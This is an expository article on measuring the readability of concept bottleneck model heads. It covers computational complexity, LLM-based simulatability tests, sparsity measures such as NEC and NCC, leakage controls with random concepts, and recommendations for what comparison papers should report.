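A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Such methods are usually practical. Nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases for NP-complete or coNP-complete questions, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are harder still, and #P-complete counting questions are harder than those.

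Neural networks are never easier than trees or linear models, which fits their reputation. Linear models are easier than trees for finding the smallest sufficient set, trees are easier for counting, and both are easy for the other two questions.

The sparrow head from the beginning shows why the first two questions are easy for a linear model. Its score is 2 × eyebrow + 1 × chest − 2 × stripes − 0.5. A bird with a warm eyebrow, a warm chest and no stripes scores 2.5, so the model labels it a Le Conte's sparrow. Removing the warm eyebrow or adding stripes would each lower the score by 2, and removing the warm chest would lower it by 1. To find the smallest change that flips the label, a program makes the largest of these changes first. One change leaves a score of 0.5, and two give −1.5, so the answer is two. To find the smallest sufficient set, the program fixes the features with the largest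 effects first and sets the rest to the values that lower the score most. With only the eyebrow fixed, the score could fall to −0.5. With the eyebrow and the absence of stripes fixed, it can't fall below 1.5, so these two features are enough. In both cases, the program only has to sort the features once and work down the list.

Counting is easy for a tree because each path covers a known number of inputs. With four concepts, a path with two tests leaves two concepts untested and covers 2² = 4 combinations. The seabird tree has paths to "seabird" with two, three and four tests, so it labels 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 of the 16 combinations as seabirds. For a linear model, a program has to count the combinations of weights that add up to more than a threshold, and no general shortcut gives the exact number.

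Designers can avoid this problem by rounding the weights to small whole numbers. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting then takes polynomial time for linear models. The counting algorithm adds one concept at a time and records how many combinations lead to each total. With 112 whole-number weights between −5 and 5, there are at most 561 totals, so about 63,000 additions replace a table with 5 × 10³³ rows. A fast approximation also exists for linear models with any weights. For neural networks, exact counting remains hard even with small whole-number weights.

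Not all of their results carry over to heads with many classes. For a linear head with 200 species, a program can still find the smallest change by comparing the predicted species with each of the other 199 in turn. Finding the smallest sufficient set becomes harder, because the same few concepts have to keep the predicted species ahead of all 199 others. This problem includes set cover, which is NP-complete, as a special case. Linear models therefore lose their advantage over trees on this question when the number of classes can grow.

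Questions about the whole head can also be harder than questions about one decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, a complexity analysis from 2024, shows that for a linear model, it is easy to check whether a set of features determines the output for a single input, but hard to check whether it does so for every input. In the sparrow head, the eyebrow and the stripes determine the label of a bird with a warm eyebrow and no stripes, but the label of a bird with a warm eyebrow and stripes also depends on the chest.

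All of these classes describe how the work grows in the worst case, so they matter little for small heads. With five yes/no concepts, a program can find the smallest change by comparing an input with the 31 others. It can find the smallest sufficient set by trying all 32 sets of concepts with every possible completion, which takes 3⁵ = 243 runs of the head. Both searches finish almost instantly, whether the head is a tree, a weighted sum or a neural network.

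Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on the worst case, and they do not present it as the definitive notion of interpretability. A task that is easy for a computer can also be hard for a person. Sorting and adding 253 weights takes polynomial time, but doing it by hand would be tedious for most people.

### Letting a language model do the simulation

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measures explanations by how well they help a language model predict a text classifier's outputs. The classifiers perform tasks such as assigning short biographies to ten occupations or judging whether film reviews are positive. The explanations use concepts that programs extract from the trained classifier's internal activations, rather than concepts built into its design. The programs describe each concept with a few words, such as "dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth".

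Each test has three phases:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the most important concepts for each class.
2. In some versions, it also sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction.
3. It predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts, without any explanation of these.

The score is the share of new texts that the language model labels the same way as the classifier. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that always gives the correct label should score only about 50%.

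The list shows only concepts that account for more than 5% of the total importance for at least one class. Symbols from "− −" to "+ +" replace the numeric weights because they worked better in preliminary tests. The simulator therefore doesn't do the arithmetic that a reader of a linear head has to do.

The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in more than 23,000 settings and cost about $7, far less than any study with people. Because it was so cheap, Poché and colleagues could compare five ways of extracting concepts with two baselines, one with no explanation and one that used the classifier's individual neurons as concepts. Non-negative matrix factorization, which describes each text as a sum of parts with no negative amounts, did best, scoring on average 7.6 percentage points higher than no explanation. Two older methods, principal component analysis and singular value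 decomposition, did slightly worse than no explanation. Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 also ranked non-negative matrix factorization first.

These averages hide a large difference between tests with the real class names and tests with labels such as "Class_0". The table gives the average gain from explanations, in percentage points, for the three best extraction methods:

| What the simulator saw | Real class names | Hidden class names |
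|---|---|---|
| Concepts for each class, no examples | +1.7 | +15.0 |
| Concepts for each class, and examples | −0.3 | +5.8 |
| The same, plus concepts for each example | −0.5 | +4.4 |

The explanations were almost useless when the simulator saw the real class names. Poché and colleagues suggest that it ignored the concepts because it could recognize, for example, a surgeon's biography without them. They hid the class names to make it rely on the explanations.

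### Long lists and missing people

A language model can also read a long list of concepts quickly and without fatigue, whereas people in the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues took longer and missed more concepts as the list grew.

ConSim's results give some support to this concern. Poché and colleagues compared the simulator's scores with several proxies and found that extraction methods with fewer active concepts per text tended to do better (the rank correlation between scores and the number of active concepts was −0.38). But scores had a weak positive correlation, 0.20, with the number of concepts displayed in the prompt. Human simulators would probably find longer lists at least somewhat harder to use.

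The researchers reply that language models give a cheap approximation of studies with people, which can show which of those studies are worth funding but does not replace them. They also note that the choice of simulator may affect which property of an explanation the test measures. They did not run the test with people, and they acknowledge that they have no proof that people would produce the same ranking. Their case for the approximation rests mainly on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), which repeated an existing user study with language models in place of the participants. That study compared causal with counterfactual explanations, which is quite different from comparing sets of concepts.

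### When the simulator already knows the answer

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, makes the results with hidden names look less convincing too. It repeated the test with newer models and found a similar ranking of extraction methods. It then added a baseline called "classes-as-concepts", which explains each prediction by naming the predicted class. For example, its explanation of "Class_0" is the concept "surgeon". This reveals nothing about how the classifier works, but it lets the simulator match the hidden labels to the real occupations and then classify the texts itself. The baseline beat every real extraction method when the names were hidden.

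The 15-point gain in the original experiment may therefore come partly from concepts that gave away the class. An explanation with the words "dentistry" and "teeth" would reveal the class almost as well as the word "dentist". The same could happen with a concept bottleneck model. In the LaBo explanation with three concepts about goldfinches, a simulator could guess the species from the concept names without using the weights.

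With real names, simulators given only the task and the list of classes scored above 70% on several datasets. If the classifier is wrong on half of the texts, a simulator has to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors to reach 70%. A simulator can thus make many of the classifier's mistakes without any information about it, perhaps because the same texts mislead both.

The content of the concepts also made surprisingly little difference. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept for dentists with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against that class. Both methods averaged 71.2%. Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse on their own.

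Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors, using tasks that a language model can't solve from prior knowledge, testing several simulators, and always including a baseline that leaks the labels. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so the results may not apply to larger models. Larger models may follow explanations better, but they probably also know more of the answers in advance.

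### Language models and people on the same task

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a 2026 paper on explanations of language models, distinguishes ordinary simulation, which it calls "forward", from counterfactual simulation. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees one input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. ConSim tests a kind of forward simulation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested counterfactual simulation with both people and language models.

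Participants saw a yes/no question and a language model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a changed version of the question. They did this first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. For the 28 people, the explanation raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The language models that did the task gained far more accuracy, about 31 percentage points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger one, averaged over all tested conditions. Some of this gain may come from these models answering more often, because they could apparently decline to guess.

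On the questions that people also answered, the language model gave the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This discouraging result is the most direct evidence here on whether language models can stand in for people. However, the human sample was small, and the explanations were free text about factual questions, not weights or rules.

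Researchers still use automated readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate model to predict outputs with and without explanations, and uses the difference in accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations are to people. It justifies this by citing earlier work that found a positive correlation between such scores and human ratings. But the results of *Evaluating Explainable AI* suggest that ratings are a weak standard.

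An automated test of a concept head could keep the simulator from using prior knowledge by replacing the concept and class names with invented words, as Yuan and colleagues did with minerals for their human participants. The simulator would have to work out the label from the written-out head and a set of concept values. But a language model that can run code would simulate a dense head as accurately as a sparse one. Its accuracy would show that the head is written out completely and correctly, but not how much work it would take a person to read it.

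## How the choice of measure changes which head design wins

Papers usually report a count to support the claim that a new head is as accurate as an older one but shorter, or as short but more accurate. Which head wins can depend as much on the measure as on the heads. Two small functions show why, because each can be written out exactly and counted in every form.

### Two functions in three forms

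Suppose a head gives a bird a certain label if at least three of five concepts are present. A linear head does this with a weight of 1 for each concept and a constant of −2.5. A rule set needs one rule for every way of choosing three concepts from five, which makes ten rules and 30 conditions. None of the rules is redundant, because a bird with exactly three of the concepts satisfies only one of them.

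A tree tests the five concepts one by one and stops as soon as three are present or three are absent. It has 20 leaves: two after three tests, six after four and twelve after five. If all 32 combinations are equally common, a quarter of birds need three tests, three-eighths need four and three-eighths need five, so the average path length is 4.125.

The other function is the seabird head from the section on rules and trees. A bird is a seabird if it has a hooked bill and webbed feet, or long wings and a gray back.

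No linear head over yes/no concepts can compute the seabird function. To see this, suppose one could, and consider four birds with exactly two features each:

| Features present | Label | What the head would need |
|---|---|---|
| bill, feet | seabird | w(bill) + w(feet) + constant > 0 |
| wings, back | seabird | w(wings) + w(back) + constant > 0 |
| bill, wings | other | w(bill) + w(wings) + constant ≤ 0 |
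| feet, back | other | w(feet) + w(back) + constant ≤ 0 |

Adding the first two lines shows that the sum of the four weights plus twice the constant must be positive. Adding the last two shows that the same total must be zero or less, so the lines can't all hold. Giving each of the two labels its own score doesn't help, because the label depends on the difference between the scores, which is also a weighted sum.

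| | At least 3 of 5 | Seabird |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a linear head | 5 | impossible |
| Rules | 10 | 2 |
| Conditions in total | 30 | 4 |
| Tree depth | 5 | 4 |
| Tree leaves | 20 | 7 |
| Average path length, all combinations equally common | 4.125 | 2.625 |

The differences grow quickly with the number of concepts. If a label requires at least 6 of 11 concepts, a linear head needs 11 weights, while a rule-based head needs 462 rules with 2,772 conditions and a tree needs 924 leaves. If a label requires both concepts from any one of five pairs, five rules with ten conditions in total are enough, but a tree built like the seabird tree has 63 leaves. A dataset whose labels depend on adding up evidence will therefore make linear heads look simple, while one whose labels depend on particular combinations of concepts will favor rules.

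A linear head can still classify 15 of the 16 combinations correctly on the seabird function, with weights of 1 for the bill and feet, 2 for the wings and back, and a constant of −3.5. It has four weights and the rules have four conditions, so the two would score about the same on a measure that counts them. But the linear head misclassifies every bird that has a hooked bill and webbed feet and neither of the other features, and these could be the most common seabirds in the data.

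Mixing units can also create a difference where none exists. A reader who goes through the seabird rules one condition at a time, and moves on when a condition fails, makes exactly the same tests as a reader of the tree. The tree seems shorter if its average path of 2.625 tests is compared with the rules' four conditions, because the path length counts the checks for one bird while the number of conditions counts everything on the page. Similarly, a reader of the linear head for "at least 3 of 5" can stop counting once three concepts are present or three are absent, because the weights are equal. The tree for that label seems to beat the linear head on single decisions only if its average of 4.125 tests is compared with the head's five weights.

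### Five weights per class

Papers on linear heads avoid mixing units by comparing models at the same NEC, the average number of nonzero weights per class. Srivastava and colleagues did this for four models that use the same version of CLIP, and added a baseline whose concept scores come from random, untrained weights. The last column gives accuracy averaged over six NEC levels from 5 to 30, and the other columns give accuracy at an NEC of 5. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

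| Model | CIFAR-10 | Birds (CUB) | ImageNet | ImageNet, six levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 67.55% | 25.37% | 18.04% | 39.63% |
| LM4CV | 53.72% | 3.63% | 3.77% | 26.65% |
| LaBo | 78.69% | 41.97% | 24.27% | 45.53% |
| Label-free CBM | 84.05% | 31.35% | 52.88% | 62.24% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55% | 60.38% | 59.74% | 62.70% |

LM4CV did worse than random scores on every dataset. Its head is dense, so at an NEC of 5 it had only five concepts to distinguish all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Five yes/no concepts have only 32 combinations, so a head that used them could predict at most 32 classes. LM4CV's continuous scores allow more, but apparently not many more. The random baseline had 4,096 scores on ImageNet, and each class could use a different five.

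Srivastava and colleagues attribute LM4CV's poor result to its dense head. That is a fair criticism of dense heads, but the result is little evidence about the quality of LM4CV's concepts. LaBo has no built-in way to control NEC either, but for LaBo they trained a new sparse head on the existing concept scores. Doing the same for LM4CV would have tested its concepts better.

The comparison also depends on the NEC level. At an NEC of 5, VLG-CBM beats Label-free CBM on ImageNet by 6.9 percentage points, but its average lead over the six levels is only 0.5 points. For someone willing to read 20 weights per class, accuracy is a much weaker reason to choose one over the other.

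With few classes, a fixed NEC restricts even sparse heads. The limit of 15 concepts for three classes was the main argument for NCC, which counts the concepts that make up most of a class score on each image. De Santis, Tong and colleagues trained their own model, M-CBM, to a level of 5 on both measures, so we can see what the restriction costs:

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy at NEC 5 | Accuracy at NCC 5 |
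|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | 69.38% | 72.75% |
| Birds | 200 | 72.54% | 73.70% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 71.23% | 72.18% |

The gap is largest for the dataset with the fewest classes, which is consistent with the argument. However, the skin-lesion classes differ greatly in size. Balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, improves only from 68.97% to 70.14%, about as much as accuracy on the other two datasets. VLG-CBM also lost almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10, where an NEC of 5 allows at most 50 concepts. It reached 88.55%, compared with an average of 88.63% over the six levels. The restriction is real, but these results don't suggest that it usually reduces accuracy by much.

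### Five contributing concepts

M-CBM takes its concepts from an ordinary image classifier already trained on the task. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, splits the classifier's internal features into parts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 names each part from example images, then labels up to about 1,000 images for each concept. De Santis, Tong and colleagues compared M-CBM with three earlier models at matched NCC. "Average" again means the average over six NCC levels from 5 to 30.

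| Model | Birds, NCC 5 | Birds, average | Skin lesions, NCC 5 | Skin lesions, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 71.09% | 61.44% | 67.55% | 62.20% | 69.08% |
| DN-CBM | 48.12% | 66.19% | 43.92% | 56.08% | 60.23% | 69.98% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.12% | 72.25% | 64.55% | 72.61% | – | – |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 74.18% | 72.75% | 75.51% | 72.18% | 73.64% |
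| Original classifier | 76.67% | – | 79.37% | – | 76.15% | – |

M-CBM wins every column, but its lead depends heavily on the NCC level. On birds, it is 15.6 points ahead of Label-free CBM at an NCC of 5 but only 3.1 points ahead on average. The order of the other models can also change. On ImageNet, Label-free CBM is ahead of DN-CBM at an NCC of 5 but behind it on average.

Differences in the heads can't explain all of this. DN-CBM works only with CLIP, whereas the other models used networks trained on the dataset in question. The table shows the better of DN-CBM's two CLIP versions. VLG-CBM has no ImageNet result because labeling the images for the modified version would have taken about 300 days on one GPU. Leakage is the reason for the modification, and it also changes how the earlier results at an NEC of 5 look.

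### Trees with a height limit

Researchers can't match NEC across different forms of head, so they have to restrict size in another way. Barbiero and colleagues limited the height of their decision trees to 5 for tasks with two classes and 30 for the 200 bird species, to make their rules comparable in length to those of other methods. The next table adds the accuracy of the written-out rules, measured as an average F1 score.

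| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Network's formulas | Tree's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 79.05 | 77.53 | 66.93 | 69.15 |
| Political systems | 94.51 | 85.61 | 89.88 | 85.45 |
| Even and odd digits | 99.81 | 99.75 | 99.62 | 99.74 |
| Birds | 92.95 | 81.62 | 95.24 | 89.36 |

The entropy-based network is more accurate than the trees on all four datasets. But if we compare what a reader sees, the trees win on two of them. Both margins are small, and the one on the intensive-care data is about the size of the reported standard errors.

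The height limit didn't make the rules equally long either. On birds, the trees' rules had 45.92 conditions per species and the network's formulas had 3.74. Barbiero and colleagues report no trees without the limit, so it is unclear how much it reduced accuracy. The limit of 30 for birds seems generous, since a balanced tree can separate 200 species in eight levels. A limit of 5 allows at most 32 leaves and could reduce accuracy more. On the political data, a random forest, which combines many trees, reached 93.08%, so tests on these concepts can predict the label much better than the single small tree did.

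The paper also leaves trees out of its fidelity table because a tree's rules trivially match the tree. That reason is correct, but the omission leaves only the ψ network for comparison, so the entropy-based network appears to have the highest fidelity even though the trees have 100% on every dataset.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo repeated the comparison with concept sets that leave out information needed for the label, and included the trees' fidelity. For birds they kept only 45 concepts. In the digit task, the model predicts which digit an image shows from concepts such as the digit's length and thickness.

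| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Formulas' accuracy | Formulas' fidelity | Tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shapes | 52.26 | 25.01 | 77.81 | 48.42 |
| Birds, 45 concepts | 65.23 | 42.37 | 46.87 | 55.59 |
| Intensive care | 83.34 | 68.94 | 56.11 | 83.05 |

In every comparison, the network predicts more accurately, while the tree has more accurate rules and higher fidelity. Ragkousis and Parbhoo explain that the network's formulas lack some necessary conditions, so one input can satisfy the formulas of several classes. The gap in rule accuracy may be somewhat overstated, because the trees' figures are identical to their ordinary accuracy, while the formulas' figures seem to be F1 scores. Still, the tree is fairly clearly the better choice if people will rely on the printed rules, and the network is better if they will only look at its predictions.

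### Why random concepts can predict the label

All of these comparisons treat accuracy as evidence that a head uses its concepts well. Leakage undermines this evidence, because if label information is hidden in the concept scores, a short and accurate head can still be a misleading explanation of its predictions.

For example, suppose a network has two internal features, z₁ and z₂, and the best classifier on them is 3z₁ + z₂. Someone creates two arbitrary scores, z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, and names them "webbed feet" and "hooked bill". A head that computes 2 × (webbed feet) + 1 × (hooked bill) gives 3z₁ + z₂. It has only two weights and is as accurate as the original classifier, even though the names don't describe what the scores measure.

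The theorem on random concepts by Srivastava and colleagues is a general version of this example. A network has d features, and each of k concept scores is a random weighted sum of them. For any linear classifier on the features, with weights w, the best linear head on the random scores has an expected squared error of at most

λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k is less than d, and 0 otherwise.

Here λ measures how much the features vary, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. As in the example, if there are at least as many random scores as features, the head can almost certainly solve for the features and apply the original weights without error. With fewer scores, the head can reproduce only the part of w that lies in the directions the scores cover. On average, this part contains a fraction k/d of ‖w‖², and the remaining 1 − k/d is lost.

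The bird classifier in these experiments has 512 features and its random baseline has 512 scores, so a dense head on those scores could exactly reproduce any linear classifier on the features.

The researchers argue that a low NEC leaves each class with too few scores to do this. On CIFAR-10, random scores gave nearly the best possible accuracy when NEC was high and did much worse when it was low, while VLG-CBM's accuracy hardly fell. But the theorem doesn't prove that a low NEC is enough. It covers scores drawn at random and used together, whereas a sparse head can pick the most useful five for each class. With 512 scores, there are about 290 billion possible sets of five.

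The experiments show that the choice of network used to extract features can matter. On birds at an NEC of 5, random scores reached only 25.37% accuracy with CLIP features, but 68.91% with a network trained on the bird photographs. Guessing would give 0.5%. With the same bird-trained network, Label-free CBM reached 53.51% and VLG-CBM reached 75.79%. A likely reason for the high random-score result is that the network had already learned to separate the 200 species, so even random combinations of its features can help identify the species. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that an NEC of 5 keeps leakage under control. That seems reasonable for their CLIP results, but not for the bird-trained network, where random scores were about 15 points more accurate than Label-free CBM.

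### One concept that gives away the class

Leakage can also occur within a single concept score, and limiting the number of weights does not prevent it. For example, a model could have 200 "concepts" that each detect one bird species but are named after a feature, such as "large conical bill". The head needs only one weight per species, so its NEC is 1, and it can be as accurate as an ordinary classifier. This head is almost ideal by any count of weights, but it explains nothing about how the model recognizes a species.

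VLG-CBM's training data encourages this. A language model lists concepts for each class, and an object detector then looks for those concepts only in images of that class. If "large conical bill" is listed for only one species, the data marks it as absent from all images of the other 199, whatever their bills look like. A network that learns to predict this label has therefore more or less learned to recognize the species.

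De Santis, Tong and colleagues tested this in 2026 by replacing every bird concept with a random phrase such as "bird pizza", while keeping the assignment of concepts to species. With these random phrases, VLG-CBM came close to the original classifier's accuracy of 76.67% at an NCC of only about 1.5. The researchers consider the original VLG-CBM effectively a black box and exclude it from their main comparison, although it was the clear winner at an NEC of 5 in 2024 and its accuracy and counts had not changed.

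The modified VLG-CBM in the comparison checks every image for every concept. Its accuracy falls as NCC falls, as expected, and at low NCC it is slightly higher with real concepts than with random phrases.

M-CBM passes the same test only at low NCC. On birds, its real concepts beat random phrases at NCC levels from 3 to 5, but the two perform similarly from about 10 upward. De Santis, Tong and colleagues acknowledge that NCC does not eliminate leakage. Five of the six levels in the averages are 10 or higher, so M-CBM's average of 74.18% on birds is weak evidence that its concepts are meaningful, and its 73.70% at an NCC of 5 is better evidence.

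Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, for naming and labeling the concepts. On birds, the concept predictions got much worse, falling from 90.04% to 74.49% (guessing gives 50%), but average species accuracy barely changed, from 74.18% to 74.02%. On ImageNet, average accuracy fell from 73.64% to 68.76%. The researchers suggest that leakage may explain why accuracy fell less on birds.

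Other common checks, such as human ratings, could miss the problem. Srivastava and colleagues showed people the top five concepts from two models for 200 images and asked which explanation was more reasonable. VLG-CBM scored 3.33 out of 5 against Label-free CBM, where 3 means equally reasonable. But if a concept labelled "large conical bill" actually detects a species, the explanation will still look reasonable to people when the photograph shows a bird with a large conical bill.

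*Clarity* argues that a model with high accuracy, high sparsity and wrong concepts behaves just like one with leakage. Including precision in the score catches concepts that are often active for birds without the named feature. But precision, too, would miss a concept that is named after a bill shape and detects only one species with that bill, since every bird that activates it has the named feature. Catching this would also require checking how often the concept stays inactive for other birds with the same bill.

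### Finding leakage in a tree

The trees of Ragkousis and Parbhoo, which add tests on probabilities only after the yes/no tests, can locate leakage instead of only limiting it. The researchers define leakage as the information that the probabilities give about the label when the yes/no values are already known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, y is the label, c stands for the yes/no concepts and ĉ for their probabilities. In the tree, the leaked information is the drop in entropy from each additional split. For example, a leaf with ten birds from each of two species has an entropy of 1 bit. If a split on a probability puts eight birds of one species and two of the other on each side, each side has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the split uses 0.28 bits of leaked information.

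One example concerns two woodpeckers that the yes/no concepts can't tell apart. The additional split checks whether the probability of a solid breast pattern is at least 70%, which is more typical of the red-headed woodpecker than of the red-bellied one. A reader can ignore this split and use only the yes/no tests.

The method also shows how much of a gain in accuracy may come from leakage. With 45 bird concepts, a tree on yes/no values reached 46.51% accuracy. Adding the restricted splits raised this to 47.39%, and letting the tree use probabilities everywhere raised it to 55.59%. The last tree is the most accurate, but any of its tests, including the first, can be a threshold on a probability.

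Training both stages together increases leakage. In a small task with three digits, when the stages were trained one after the other, one path's accuracy rose from 44.91% to 57.70% with 0.23 bits of leakage. When they were trained together, it rose from 44.91% to 80.65% with 0.97 bits. A comparison on accuracy and tree size alone would favor joint training despite its greater leakage.

However, this method would miss the species detectors. It measures what the probabilities add to the yes/no labels, and in class-conditioned data those labels already reveal the class. Adding the probabilities would not improve the tree, so the measured leakage would be close to zero. The test with random phrases detects this kind of leakage, while the tree detects the kind that depends on the probabilities' decimals, so neither can replace the other.

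### A head with nothing to count

Some newer heads have no weights, rules or tests for a reader to count. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the head, without training it further. An ordinary concept bottleneck model first scores the concepts and proposes a few candidate classes. The language model then gets the names of the concepts that seem to be present, examples from each candidate class and, optionally, a description of each class. It writes a short analysis and picks a candidate. Users can reply in plain language, for example by saying that a bird's bill is orange-red.

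Using a language model of 70 billion parameters as the head raised accuracy on birds from 75.2% to 81.5%, close to the 82.5% of an ordinary classifier. This head is more accurate than the linear head, but the two can't be compared on readability because NEC, NCC, number of conditions and path length are all undefined for a language model. One could count the words in its written analysis, but nothing guarantees that the analysis describes how the model chose the label.

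The linear head is also still used. In one tested setting, it narrowed the 200 species to two before the language model processed the bird, so a person who wants to understand the whole decision would have to read the linear head too.

Leaked information can still affect which species are on the list of candidates in He and colleagues' method, because the candidates come from a classifier that uses the concept scores. They say that using concept names instead of scores prevents leakage, but this removes the decimals only from what the language model reads. The language model's answer can also depend on knowledge of birds that is not in the concepts. The class descriptions matter too, since removing them lowered a smaller model's accuracy on birds from 77.5% to 65.5%.

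### What a comparison should report

These cases suggest six things that a paper should report if it claims that one head is more readable than another.

1. **The scope of the claim.** The paper should say whether it is about reading the whole head or one decision. For "at least 3 of 5", the tree looks better than the linear head on one and much worse on the other.
2. **More than one count.** For a linear head, these should include NEC, the total number of nonzero weights and the number of concepts in use, which would have made LM4CV's five-concept vocabulary obvious. For rules, they should include the total number of conditions after simplification, and for trees, the number of leaves and the average path length, with the data used to compute it. In a comparison between forms, the checks for one decision belong in one column and everything on the page in another.
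3. **Accuracy at several sizes.** A curve is better than a single level or an average, because both can hide a change in the order. Every model should use the same first stage where possible. If the researchers limit the size of one competitor, they should also show its results without the limit.
4. **Fidelity with a baseline.** Heads that are already rules belong in the table with 100%. Extracted formulas need a comparison with trivial ones, such as a formula that never applies, and the paper should report how accurate the formulas are by themselves.
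5. **A control with random concepts.** Random scores test whether the head can rebuild the network's features, and random names that go through the same labeling process test whether the labels give away the class. Researchers should run both at every size on the accuracy curve. Only the accuracy above these controls is evidence that the concepts' meanings matter.
6. **A task for people.** Participants should predict or check the head's output from its written-out form, with heads of different sizes from the same curve. Asking which explanation looks more reasonable is not a substitute.

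Labeling the images cost De Santis, Tong and colleagues about $0.14 per concept, so the fifth item, a control with random names, would cost around $40 for their 278 bird concepts and around $370 for ImageNet. The human task is probably the most expensive item, but testing two or three heads that the other measures rank differently would be enough to show which measure to trust for that task.
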